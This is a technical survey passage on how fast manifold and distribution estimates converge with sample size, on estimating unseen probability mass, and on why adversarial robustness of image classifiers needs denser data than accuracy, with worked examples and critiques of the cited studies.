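In one dimension the widest cells contribute most to the total, so it falls as 1/√n, the same rate as for the three brightness bins. Above two dimensions the narrowest cells contribute most. Refining the grid can stop when each cell holds about one example. The cell width w is then n^(−1/k), and the contribution at that width is also n^(−1/k).

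The same rate is a lower bound for any n points, however carefully someone chooses or weights them. Small enough balls around the points leave out at least a fixed share of the probability, which has to travel at least the radius of the balls. Unlike the covering radius, the Wasserstein distance has no logarithmic factor above two dimensions, because the few unusually large holes have little effect on an average. Halving the distance in ten dimensions still takes about 1,000 times the data.

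Real data lie only near a manifold, at best. Weed and Bach show that if the data lie within ε of a k-dimensional set, and the whole space has diameter 1, the Wasserstein distance still falls at the k-dimensional rate until n is about (3ε)^(−k). The higher dimension of the noise can slow it down only after that. With k = 5 and ε = 0.01, the faster rate lasts until n is about 41 million.

These results are much more informative about the rate of convergence than about the size of the error. In the example just given, Weed and Bach's bound has a constant of about 60, so even with 41 million examples it guarantees only that the distance is below 1.8, which is uninformative because the distance can't exceed 1.

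### Estimating the manifold between the examples

The error in an estimate of the manifold can be much smaller than the spacing between examples, because a smooth surface bends little over short distances. *Non-Asymptotic Rates for Manifold, Tangent Space, and Curvature Estimation* (Aamari and Levrard, 2017) states that a point of the manifold at distance r from an example lies within r²/(2τ) of the tangent space at that example, where τ is the reach. With a reach of 1, a point 0.1 from the example is at most 0.005 from the tangent space.

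The usual benchmark is the *minimax rate*, the rate that the best possible method achieves on the manifold hardest for it. In *Minimax Manifold Estimation*, Genovese, Perone-Pacifico and colleagues (2010) found that the minimax Hausdorff distance falls as n^(−2/(2+k)), up to a logarithmic factor. They assumed a compact manifold without boundary, a reach above a fixed minimum, and noise that moves each example perpendicular to the manifold by less than the reach.

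The exponent comes from the size of the largest bump on the manifold that can go undetected in a sample of n points. A bump of height γ on a flat k-dimensional surface must be about √γ wide, because the minimum reach limits how sharply the surface can bend. The bump therefore covers about γ^(k/2) of the surface. Noise blurs the surface into a band of fixed thickness, and the bump shifts its part of the band by γ, so it changes the distribution by about γ^(k/2) × γ = γ^((k+2)/2). If n times this change is less than about 1, the sample probably looks the same with or without the bump, and no method can tell the two surfaces apart. The largest γ for which this holds is about n^(−2/(2+k)).

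Without noise, any example that lands on the bump reveals it, so the change is γ^(k/2) and the rate improves to n^(−2/k). If the manifold is smoother, with s bounded derivatives, a bump of height γ must be at least about γ^(1/s) wide, and the same argument gives a faster rate of n^(−s/k). Aamari and Levrard proved that this is the minimax rate when noise is negligible, again up to a logarithmic factor. Their estimator fits a small polynomial patch around each example and takes the union of the patches.

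The table shows how much more data it takes to halve each kind of error, ignoring logarithms.

| Measure | Rate | k = 2 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering radius | n^(−1/k) | 4 times | 1,024 times |
| Wasserstein distance | n^(−1/k) | 4 times | 1,024 times |
| Hausdorff distance, with noise | n^(−2/(2+k)) | 4 times | 64 times |
| Hausdorff distance, no noise, s = 2 | n^(−2/k) | 2 times | 32 times |
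| Hausdorff distance, no noise, s = 4 | n^(−4/k) | 1.4 times | 5.7 times |

The better rates are hard to use in practice. Genovese and colleagues call their optimal estimator impractical, and the error of the simple one they offer instead falls only as (log n / n)^(1/d), which depends on the ambient dimension. They also warn that other kinds of noise give very different rates. Aamari and Levrard's method requires k and s in advance, and its patches don't join up into one smooth surface. They also show that the manifold must have a minimum reach. If two sheets may come arbitrarily close, no method can reliably estimate even the tangent directions at a point, however large the sample, because the nearby examples could belong to either sheet. It is also doubtful that images have many bounded derivatives, given how sharply the path of a single moving pixel turns.

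### Learning the projection onto the manifold

*Learning the Projection onto the Data Support* (Chen and Slepčev, 2026) gives a training objective for a neural network that, in theory, approximates the manifold with an error smaller than the sample's covering radius. The network T learns the *projection*, the function that sends each point near the manifold to the nearest point on it. Training uses the examples and noisy points within a distance δ of them. The loss penalizes T for moving an example, for giving different outputs along the straight line from an input to its output, for sending a noisy point further than a smaller distance δ₀ from the data, and for moving any point by more than δ. The learned manifold is the set of T's outputs.

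Their theorem says that every minimizer of this loss yields a smooth k-dimensional manifold M̂ that passes through all the examples and satisfies

$$H(\hat M, M) \le C\,\frac{h^2}{\delta}$$

for some constant C. If h is 0.01 and δ is 0.1, then h²/δ is 0.001, ten times smaller than the covering radius. The network can't reach the minimum by memorizing examples, as a diffusion model can, because separate points don't form a k-dimensional surface.

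The theorem assumes the following:

- The true manifold is compact, connected and smooth, with no boundary and a positive reach, and the examples lie exactly on it.
- The noise distance δ is a sufficiently small fraction of the reach, and δ₀ is a sufficiently small fraction of δ.
- The covering radius h is no larger than δ₀.
- T is twice continuously differentiable and minimizes the loss exactly, with an integral over all nearby points in place of a finite set of noisy ones.

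The paper states the theorem informally and leaves the proof to companion work by Slepčev and Ullrich, so "sufficiently small" and C have no numerical values. If the examples are drawn at random from a density bounded away from zero, h falls as (log n / n)^(1/k), so for a fixed δ the error falls as (log n / n)^(2/k). Aamari and Levrard's bound already allows this rate for s = 2, and the theorem adds that an ordinary network objective reaches it without k being known.

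Making h small can require a very large sample. By Reznikov and Saff's formula, a covering radius of 0.01 requires about 2,450 random examples on a circle of radius 1, but about 4 × 10²² on a ten-dimensional sphere. The theorem guarantees an improvement on the sample only if the sample already covers the manifold well.

In their experiments, Chen and Slepčev looked for the smallest sample for which the network's outputs were, on average, within 0.02 of a k-dimensional torus, a product of k circles of radius 1.

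| Dimension k | Examples needed | Average error in 2k ambient dimensions | Average error in 256 ambient dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.0042 | 0.0057 |
| 2 | 120 | 0.0165 | 0.0118 |
| 3 | 450 | 0.0177 | 0.0169 |
| 4 | 1,616 | 0.0176 | 0.0131 |
| 5 | 4,829 | 0.0186 | 0.0120 |

The number of examples needed grew by a factor of about 3.6 with each added dimension, and at that rate ten dimensions would require about three million. Placing the same torus in 256 dimensions did not worsen the results, as the theory of intrinsic dimension predicts. But these errors are averages, whereas the Hausdorff distance is a maximum. The experiments also left out the penalty for moving points too far and used values of δ at least as large as the reach, so they don't test the theorem directly.

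Chen and Slepčev also measured the Wasserstein distance for a two-dimensional torus in 256 dimensions. The 480 training examples were 0.192 from a set of true samples, and the network's outputs were 0.099 from it. Weed and Bach's lower bound doesn't rule this out, because it limits how closely n points can approximate the distribution, and a network can generate any number of points.

### Tests on images of known geometry

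Koulakis and Seibold compared such rates with real fitting errors. They used simple shapes, the dSprites images with one to four varying factors, and COIL-20, which contains photographs of 20 objects on a turntable. They also varied the size and rotation of the COIL-20 objects within the picture. Because they generated each family from known factors, they knew k and could sample the manifold densely.

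For each test image, their main method finds the nearest training images, fits a k-dimensional plane through them with more weight on the nearer ones, and moves the test image to the closest point on the plane. The error is the greatest distance any of 500 test images moved. For images, Koulakis and Seibold varied the training set from 1% to 100% of the available data and ran each size three times. They then fitted a power law n^(−A) to the errors and compared A with two theoretical exponents. One is 2/(2+k), from Genovese and colleagues, and the other is 1/k, which Koulakis and Seibold derived from a 2018 result by Fefferman and colleagues.

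| Data | k | 2/(2+k) | 1/k | Measured A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| dSprites | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| dSprites | 3 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| dSprites | 4 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| COIL-20 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Sphere | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Torus | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Koulakis and Seibold conclude that the measured exponents are closer to 1/k than to 2/(2+k). This is true for the image families with three or four dimensions, but in one dimension 2/(2+k) is closer, and in two dimensions the two formulas give the same exponent.

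They also argue that flat patches should give an exponent near 1/k. But Aamari and Levrard's noise-free rate for s = 2 is 2/k, and flat patches can achieve it. In two dimensions that exponent is 1, which fits the sphere and the torus much better than 0.5 does. The images would then be the unusual case, since their errors fell at less than half the expected rate. One likely reason is that neighbouring images were too far apart for a flat patch to fit. The four-dimensional dSprites family has only 16 values per factor, so successive rotations differ by 22.5 degrees. These families also have edges, where size and position reach their limits, while the theorems assume manifolds without boundary.

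An exponent of 0.22 means that halving the worst error takes about 23 times the data. Koulakis and Seibold also trained an autoencoder on the four-dimensional dSprites. This network compresses each image to a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Its exponent was 0.11, which would mean that halving the worst error takes more than 500 times the data, although a power law fitted those errors poorly.

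The experiments test only how fast the error falls. Koulakis and Seibold chose the constants in the theoretical curves to fit the measured errors, because the constants from the proofs are too large to be useful. They also measured only the distance from the true manifold to the fitted one, so they would have missed any spurious parts of the fitted manifold. No family had more than four dimensions, far fewer than the lowest estimates for photographs.

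### Estimating the probability of unseen types

All of these rates depend on quantities that are unknown for real data, such as the dimension and the reach. If the data fall into distinct types, such as species of animal, we can use the sample itself to estimate how much it has missed. The *missing mass* is the total probability of the types that don't appear in the sample, or equivalently the probability that the next example belongs to a new type. As *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) points out, the observed frequencies alone don't give this estimate, because they assign all the probability to types already seen.

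The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the sample size:

$$\hat M_0 = \frac{\text{number of types seen exactly once}}{n}$$

Suppose that 10,000 wildlife photographs show 900 species, 300 of which appear in only one photograph. The estimate is that 300/10,000, or 3%, of further photographs will show a species not yet in the collection.

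This works because a photograph removed at random from the sample can be treated as a new one. Its species is missing from the other 9,999 exactly when it is one of the 300 photographs whose species appears only once, which happens 3% of the time. The estimate is therefore exactly right, on average, for a sample of 9,999 photographs.

The estimate is accurate in absolute terms. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its average squared error is between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n for the least favourable distribution. For 10,000 photographs, the typical error is therefore at most about 0.8 percentage points. The missing mass also varies little from sample to sample. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes an upper bound of e^(−ε²n) on the chance that the missing mass exceeds its average by ε or more, which is 1.8% for ε = 0.02 and n = 10,000.

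An estimate can be accurate in absolute terms but poor in relative terms. Suppose that one species has a probability of 0.0001 and all the others are common. A sample of 10,000 misses the rare species 37% of the time. Its estimated probability is then zero, which is off by only 0.0001, but nothing in the sample shows that a species is missing. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator can be reliable in relative terms without assumptions about the distribution. According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), the Good–Toulmin estimator, the standard method for predicting how many new species a larger sample would contain, works well up to a doubling of the sample but can become unstable beyond that.

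Every photograph differs from every other in some pixel, so if each distinct image counted as a type, every type would be seen once and the estimate would be 100%. For whole images, a distance r can replace types. If 800 of 10,000 images have no other image within r, then by the same removal argument, about 8% of new images will be further than r from every image in the collection. Unlike the covering radius, which measures the worst coverage, this percentage measures the average coverage of the distribution.

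The Good–Turing estimate applies only to the distribution the examples came from. If the photographers never went out at dusk, species that appear only then can't be among those seen once. As the daytime collection grew, the estimate could fall to zero even if a fifth of the animals in the target distribution were active only at dusk.

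## Why robustness needs denser data than accuracy

A classifier has perfect standard accuracy if it correctly classifies every input the target distribution can produce. When those inputs lie on a data manifold, a classifier with perfect accuracy can still misclassify points just off the manifold. Most small changes to an image produce such points, because most directions lead off the manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, 2018) argue from this that classifying points correctly near the manifold requires denser training data than classifying them correctly on it.

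### The argument from the tube

They start by assuming that each class has its own manifold, that these manifolds don't touch, and that every point on them has a definite label. An attacker may pick any point on the data manifold M and move it by up to ε. A robust classifier must therefore be right throughout the *ε-tube*, the set of all points within ε of M:

$$M^{\varepsilon} = \{x : \min_{y \in M} \|x-y\| \le \varepsilon\}$$

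The tube has all d dimensions even though M has only k. The tube around a circle is a flat ring of width 2ε in the plane and a solid doughnut in three-dimensional space.

Adversarial training alters each training example by up to a fixed amount. As their next premise, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell model it as a learner that is right within a ball around each example and may do anything elsewhere. The last premise is that, in high codimension, these balls fill very little of the tube. If all the premises hold, adversarial training leaves most of the tube unprotected.

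Let g be half the smallest distance between any two classes. (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell call this the reach, but it differs from the reach τ used so far.) If ε is larger than g, the tubes of at least two classes overlap, and no classifier can label every point in both correctly.

The shape of the tube depends on how changes are measured. For two concentric spheres of radii 1 and 3 in 500 dimensions, the best boundary against changes of limited straight-line length lies halfway between them, 1 from each. If the limit is on the change in each coordinate instead, the best boundary comes within 0.12 of the inner sphere, by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula. A network trained against per-pixel changes can therefore be weak against changes limited only in straight-line length, even with unlimited data.

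### How dense the sample must be

A *nearest-neighbour classifier* gives each input the label of the closest training example. Suppose every point of each class manifold is within h of an example of its own class. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the following densities are enough for correctness throughout the tube:

$$\text{nearest neighbour: } h \le 2(g-\varepsilon), \qquad \text{balls of radius } g\text{: } h \le g-\varepsilon$$

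For the proof, take a point q in the tube around class A. It is within ε of the manifold of A, so it is within ε + h of some example of A. The classes are at least 2g apart, so q is at least 2g − ε from every example of another class. The nearest example therefore has the right label if ε + h ≤ 2g − ε, which gives the first condition. The ball-based learner is guaranteed to label q correctly only if q is within g of an example of A, which holds if ε + h ≤ g.

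When ε = 0, the first condition guarantees only that nearest neighbour is accurate. When ε = g/2, h can be at most half as large, which takes 2^k times as many examples at the usual covering rate. But these conditions are sufficient and not always necessary, so they don't yet prove that robustness needs more data.

For that, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use two parallel flat plates of k dimensions, placed 2 apart so that g = 1. A step straight off a plate is at right angles to the plate, so a point at height ε is at most √(ε² + h²) from an example of its class. Nearest neighbour needs this distance to be at most 2 − ε, and the ball-based learner needs it to be at most 1. Solving for h gives

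$$h_{\text{nn}} = 2\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}, \qquad h_{\text{ball}} = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$$

On the plates these limits are also necessary. With a larger h, an unluckily placed example on the other plate can capture a point from nearest neighbour, and some points of the tube lie outside every ball. Covering a plate takes a number of examples proportional to h^(−k), so the two sample sizes compare as

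$$\frac{n_{\text{ball}}}{n_{\text{nn}}} = \left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon}}\right)^{k} \ge 2^{k/2}$$

The table applies these formulas to ten-dimensional plates. It counts examples in multiples of what nearest neighbour needs for accuracy alone.

| ε | Nearest neighbour | Ball-based learner | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 4,300 | 135 |
| 0.9 | 100,000 | 4.1 million | 41 |

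The nearest-neighbour column supports the claim about robustness most directly, because the classifier and the plates stay the same and only ε changes. But both columns describe worst cases. The first allows for an unlucky layout of examples, and the second for a learner that makes errors wherever the training examples allow it to. Schmidt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a statistical argument.

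A robust boundary can also require a larger network. A boundary made of straight segments needs at least three of them to separate two concentric circles of radii 1 and 3. It needs at least eight to stay 0.9 away from both circles, and at least 23 to stay 0.99 away.

### How little of the tube the balls fill

For n examples on a manifold with k-dimensional volume V, and ε no larger than the reach τ, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell bound the share of the tube that balls of radius ε can fill:

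$$\frac{\text{volume of balls}}{\text{volume of tube}} \le \frac{v_d}{v_{d-k}}\cdot\frac{n\,\varepsilon^{k}}{V}$$

Here v_d and v_(d−k) are the volumes of balls of radius 1 in d and d − k dimensions. The balls together have at most n times the volume of one d-dimensional ball. The tube has at least V times the volume of a (d − k)-dimensional ball, since one such ball sticks out at right angles from each point of the manifold. For a surface, k = 2 and v_d/v_(d−k) = 2π/d, so the bound is 2πε²n/(dV).

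Consider a square of side 1 in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image. With a grid of about 50 points, spaced 0.14 apart, every point of the square is within 0.1 of a grid point. A learner that is correct inside the balls of radius 0.1 around the grid points is therefore correct on the whole square. But those balls fill at most 2π × 0.01 × 50/784 ≈ 0.4% of the tube, the set of all points within 0.1 of the square, and the learner is not guaranteed to be correct on the rest.

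The share is so small because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. About 99.96% of the volume of the tube around the square is more than 0.099 from the square. A point that far out is inside a ball only if the nearest point on the square is within √(0.1² − 0.099²) ≈ 0.014 of a grid point.

Filling the tube would take at least 12,500 balls of this radius, even if their centres could be anywhere. The share of the tube that the balls fill is much smaller in higher intrinsic dimensions. A covering grid for a ten-dimensional cube of side 1 in the same space has about a trillion points, and the balls around them fill at most three billionths of the tube.

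### Experiments with planes, circles and digits

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested the argument on two flat squares, 20 on a side and 2 apart, in spaces of increasing dimension. The training set was a grid of 450 points with a covering radius of 1, and the test points were the centres of the grid cells. They trained networks to resist changes of up to 1 to the input. As the codimension grew, smaller and smaller attacks succeeded against these networks, while a nearest-neighbour classifier labelled every attacked point correctly.

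The layout probably favoured nearest neighbour. With a covering radius of 1, the formula for plates guarantees that nearest neighbour is correct only for ε up to 0.75. But if both squares have the same grid, as the description suggests, the nearest example to a point less than 1 from its own square is always on that square, however coarse the grid.

*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) reports that denser grids of 1,682 and 6,498 points improved the networks in low codimension but did not notably help in high codimension. Yet the densest grid has a covering radius of 0.25, so a true ball-based learner would be robust up to ε = 0.97. The networks were probably still wrong at some points inside the training balls, which a shortage of data doesn't explain.

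Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested ordinary training on two circles of radii 1 and 3, with 1,000 random training points on each. The average robustness of 20 networks fell steadily as the codimension rose from 1 to 500. They also measured the share of attacks that pointed within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle. The last column of the table gives the share expected for random directions.

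| Codimension | Attacks within 10° of straight off | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

In low codimension, the attacks are clearly biased towards directions off the circle. In codimension 500, almost every direction leads off the circle, so the 93% figure isn't evidence of any such bias.

On MNIST, they attacked Mądry and colleagues' robust network with changes of up to 0.5 per pixel. Its accuracy fell to 0%, while nearest neighbour still labelled 78% of the same altered digits correctly. But those attacks were designed to fool the network. An attack designed for nearest neighbour fooled it, and the robust network withstood that one. A change of 0.5 can also turn every pixel of every digit the same grey, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy above about 11%, the share of the most common digit.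 The experiment therefore shows that the two classifiers make different errors, but it doesn't establish that nearest neighbour is more robust.

### Weaknesses of the argument

A network may classify most of the tube correctly even when the balls cover little of its volume. The ball-based learner may do anything outside its balls, but a real network extends what it learned inside them to the points outside. The experiment with the two squares tests this well, because each test point lies exactly on the edge of the nearest balls, and any step straight off the square leaves all the balls. A learner that failed wherever its guarantee ended would have scored close to zero. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell report in the later paper that the ball-trained networks' accuracy, averaged over attack sizes, was 0.94 in codimension 10 and 0.87 in codimension 500.

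The 0.4% figure also depends heavily on giving the balls the same radius as the tube. Every point in the tube around the unit square is at most 0.1 from the square, and the nearest point on the square is at most 0.1 from a grid point. Balls of radius √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14 around the same 50 points would fill the whole tube, apart from its edges. Larger balls work only if the other classes are far enough away. They also had a drawback on MNIST, where Khoury and Hadfield-Menell raised the training limit from 0.3 to 0.4 per pixel. With enough training, the network became more robust to changes between 0.3 and 0.4 but less robust to smaller ones.

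They propose letting the training attack move anywhere within an example's *Voronoi cell*, the region closer to that example than to any other. In practice, they only require points in the region to be closer to that example than to any example of another class. The region then stretches far off the manifold and narrows where another class is near.

| Average accuracy over attack sizes | Balls | Voronoi cells |
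|---|---|---|
| Two squares, codimension 10 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Two squares, codimension 500 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

On MNIST, the network trained with balls of radius 0.4 reached 0.76, so larger balls account for much of the gain. On CIFAR-10, the new region did not change the average, which suggests that the shape of the balls isn't the main obstacle for photographs.

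Real classes may also touch. Then g is zero, the sampling conditions can't hold for any positive ε, and no amount of data makes a classifier fully robust. In *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 1,000 points from a circle of radius 1, with one label for the left half and another for the right. An attacker with ε = 0.1 can push any point within 0.1 of the dividing line across it, so even a classifier with no errors on the circle fails on 6.4% of points. The measured failure rate was 7.1% with ordinary training and 7.0% with adversarial training, so nearly all the failures came from the classes touching.

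It is unknown how common such contact between classes is among photographs. Some digits can change gradually into others, and the altered digits that nearest neighbour misclassified on MNIST had begun to look like the wrong class. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe one that most people would read as an 8 but that the robust network labelled 0 with 0.91 confidence. That label counts as correct under robust accuracy because the image started as a 0.

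### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Adversarial examples can lie on the manifold as well as off it, where the tube argument places them. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart two concentric spheres of radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. They knew the spheres exactly, so they could draw as many examples as they liked and check every label.

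After training on 50 million random points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million new ones. Gilmer and colleagues attacked the network by moving a point in small steps, returning it to its sphere after each step so that it stayed on the data manifold and kept its true label. The attack still found errors. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error it found was on average 0.18 away, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

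Their explanation is a theorem that applies to every classifier. If a classifier errs on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt d}$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. With 1% errors in 500 dimensions, this is 2.33/22.4 ≈ 0.10. Doubling the distance requires an error rate below two in a million. The reason is concentration of measure: most of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any equator, so even a small cap of errors around a pole extends almost to where most points are.

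Gilmer and colleagues also show that this robustness takes more data than accuracy does. They trained a simpler network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, described by 500 coefficients. The network is perfect if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited data, all 500 were in that range. With a million examples, well over half were outside it, but the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. The effects of the wrong coefficients cancel out for a typical point, but an attacker can look for a point where they don't. A million examples were enough for a test score of 100% but not for robustness, even against an attacker confined to the manifold.

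The spheres also show that nearest neighbour is not always preferable. The gap between them is 0.3, so the sampling condition requires a covering radius of at most 0.3 for accuracy alone, and no feasible sample of a 499-dimensional sphere is nearly that dense. At these sample sizes, a typical point on the outer sphere is about 1.64 from an inner example but 1.84 from an outer one. Nearest neighbour would therefore mislabel almost the whole outer sphere, while the network made no observed errors. Nearest neighbour's advantage on the plates depends on a sample that already covers the manifold, and a sample of photographs is very unlikely to do so.

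The two studies are compatible because each found errors in the kind of direction most common in its data. Each sphere had 499 directions along it and one leading off it, while each circle had one direction along it and up to 500 leading off it.

The theorem about spheres does not carry over directly to images either. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial set of errors that contains 1% of the digits and lies 6.59 from a digit on average. The errors of a real network with a 0.7% error rate were only 1.3 away on average. The geometry of MNIST would therefore allow much more robustness at the same error rate, and adversarial training had already increased robustness without reducing test error.

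Stutz and colleagues (2019) looked for on-manifold errors in data whose manifold is unknown. According to *Manifold-driven decomposition for adversarial robustness*, they approximated the manifold with a generative model and altered the short code from which the model generates an image, instead of the image itself. They found adversarial examples and linked them to ordinary classification errors, which suggests that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. However, the generative model only estimates the manifold. A small change to the code can also change the image a lot, so these examples may be farther from the original image than the usual limit ε.

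### Separating the two kinds of risk

Zhang and colleagues define a separate risk for each kind of change. The *normal adversarial risk* is the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified by moving up to ε at right angles to the manifold. The *in-manifold adversarial risk* is the share for which a move of up to ε to another point of the manifold is enough. For a smooth manifold and a small enough ε, they prove that

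$$R_{\text{adv}}(\varepsilon) \le R_{\text{std}} + R_{\text{normal}}(\varepsilon) + R_{\text{in}}(2\varepsilon) + R_{\text{nearby}}(\varepsilon)$$

R_adv is the share of inputs that fail under the worst change in any direction, and R_std is the ordinary error rate. The distance doubles in the in-manifold term because the altered input is within ε of both the original and the manifold, so its nearest point on the manifold can be up to 2ε from the original. The last term counts inputs that have neither an in-manifold nor a normal adversarial example but lie near an input with a normal one.

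That last term can account for the entire risk. Zhang and colleagues take a line segment of length 1 on which every point has the same label. Their classifier assigns that label on the segment and far above and below it, except in 100 notches, each 0.0001 wide, where the wrong label begins at a height of ε/2. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can reach the wrong label from only 1% of the points by moving perpendicular to the segment, and from none by moving along it. But every point is within 0.005 of a notch, so the attacker can reach the wrong label from any point by moving diagonally. Checking the perpendicular direction at a finite sample of points could easily miss all the notches.

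If the normal risk is zero, the last term disappears. The journal version, *Manifold-driven decomposition for adversarial robustness*, therefore suggests training only against changes at right angles to the manifold, which might add robustness without reducing accuracy. The toy experiments of Zhang and colleagues offer little support for this. On a flat square divided by a wavy line, with ε = 0.5, the adversarial risk was 24.7% after ordinary training, 25.0% after training against right-angle changes and 18.6% after standard adversarial training. The two classes met on the square, so protecting against changes that lead off it could help little.

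### Guarantees along the estimated manifold

In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) use the sample to estimate which changes are natural, and guarantee robustness to those. Their method builds on *randomized smoothing*, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and outputs the label the classifier gives most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction and the most common label has a probability of at least p, no change shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the output. With 100 noisy copies and a permitted failure rate of 0.1%, the highest p that can be guaranteed is 0.933, even if all copies agree, so the guaranteed radius is at most 1.5σ.

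Randomized Manifold Smoothing changes the shape of the noise. For each image, it finds the 500 nearest training images and computes the main directions in which they differ and the variance λ along each. It then adds noise with standard deviation σ√λ along those directions and none in any other. Dividing by √λ along each direction makes the noise equally large in all of them, so the standard theorem applies and guarantees a ball of radius r. Undoing the rescaling turns the ball into an ellipsoid that extends r√λ along each direction. If r is 1.5 and the neighbours vary with a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the guarantee extends 3 in the first and 0.15 in the second.

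Niazi and colleagues tested the method on 100 photographs of faces, using a classifier that detects smiles. The table shows the percentage of photographs whose label was both correct and guaranteed. For the two middle columns, they scaled ordinary noise down to the typical length of the manifold noise.

| σ | Ordinary smoothing | Same length, all directions | Same length, neighbours' directions | Manifold smoothing |
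|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 80 | 89 | 91 |
| 1.0 | 45 | 47 | 82 | 86 |

The first column is not a fair comparison because ordinary noise was more than six times as long at the same σ. Its 45% mostly comes from a classifier that has collapsed to predicting "no smile". Among the methods with equal noise length, most of the gain at σ = 1 came from leaving out the other directions, and four points came from scaling the noise to the variance.

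The formal guarantee holds however badly the sample represents the manifold, because the theorem works for any fixed noise shape. What depends on the sample is whether the ellipsoid covers natural changes. For m neighbours from a training set of n examples, Niazi and colleagues derive a relative error in the ellipsoid of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}} + \frac{1}{\tau}\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^{1/k}$$

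The first term is the noise from estimating directions with few neighbours. The second is the error from treating a curved neighbourhood as flat, and it grows as the neighbours get further away. Using more neighbours reduces the first term but increases the second. Only a denser sample reduces the second without increasing the first. The table sets τ and the unknown constants to 1 and uses 500 neighbours, so only the trend matters.

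| Intrinsic dimension k | Training examples | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200,000 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 200 million | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 30 | 200,000 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 200 million | 0.24 | 0.65 |

A thousand times as much data halves the curvature error in ten dimensions but reduces it by only a fifth in thirty. The face experiments are consistent with this trade-off. At high noise, 128 or 1,000 neighbours generally gave worse results than 250 to 750.

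The main experiments also depart from the theory, which assumes that the method keeps only the k directions along the manifold. Niazi and colleagues kept all the directions that 500 neighbours span, up to 499, while neighbour-based estimates of the intrinsic dimension of photographs are below 60. Some of the ellipsoid's directions therefore probably lead off the manifold. The guarantee also requires the noise to keep the shape computed for the original image, so it doesn't cover a system that recomputes the shape from the altered image's neighbours.

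Robustness of this kind is much weaker than correctness throughout the ε-tube. The face photographs have 150,528 pixel values, but the ellipsoid extends in at most 499 directions, so almost any change by an attacker who can alter pixels freely falls outside it. Niazi and colleagues intend the method for natural variation, not such attacks. Even then, the ellipsoid can only include variation that occurs among the neighbours. When the researchers left photographs of people in glasses out of both the training data and the neighbours, then tested on people wearing glasses, the share of labels that were both correct and guaranteed fell well below its usual level.

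## What more and better data do for robustness

The tube argument shows that one cautious kind of learner needs a denser sample to be robust. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for one simple distribution, every learner needs more examples to be robust than to be accurate.

### The Gaussian model

In their Gaussian model, each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input x with d coordinates:

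$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g$$

Here θ is an unknown vector of length √d, for example a list of d entries that are each 1 or −1, and g is standard normal noise. The noise level σ can be as high as a constant times d^(1/4), so a single coordinate gives almost no information about the label.

One example is still enough for a standard error of at most 1%. The learner stores w = yx and labels a new input by the sign of the weighted sum w·x. The weak evidence adds up over the d coordinates, while the noise mostly cancels.

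The noise in w doesn't cancel under attack. An attacker who can shift every coordinate by ε lowers the weighted sum by ε times the total absolute size of the entries of w, and most of that total is noise. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in w by a factor of √n. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, when ε is a constant of at most 1/4 and d is large, the number of examples needed for robustness satisfies

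$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

for some constants c and c′. Below the lower limit, any learner's expected robust error is close to one half, which is no better than giving every input the same label.

For example, take d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.25. With one training example, the weighted sum for a new input with label +1 averages 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier almost never errs. But the absolute values of the entries of w add up to about 40,700, so the attacker can lower the weighted sum by ε times that, or about 10,200, which is more than its average. The table gives the errors for a typical training sample.

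| Training examples | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.01% | 53% |
| 2 | under 0.01% | 7% |
| 3 | under 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

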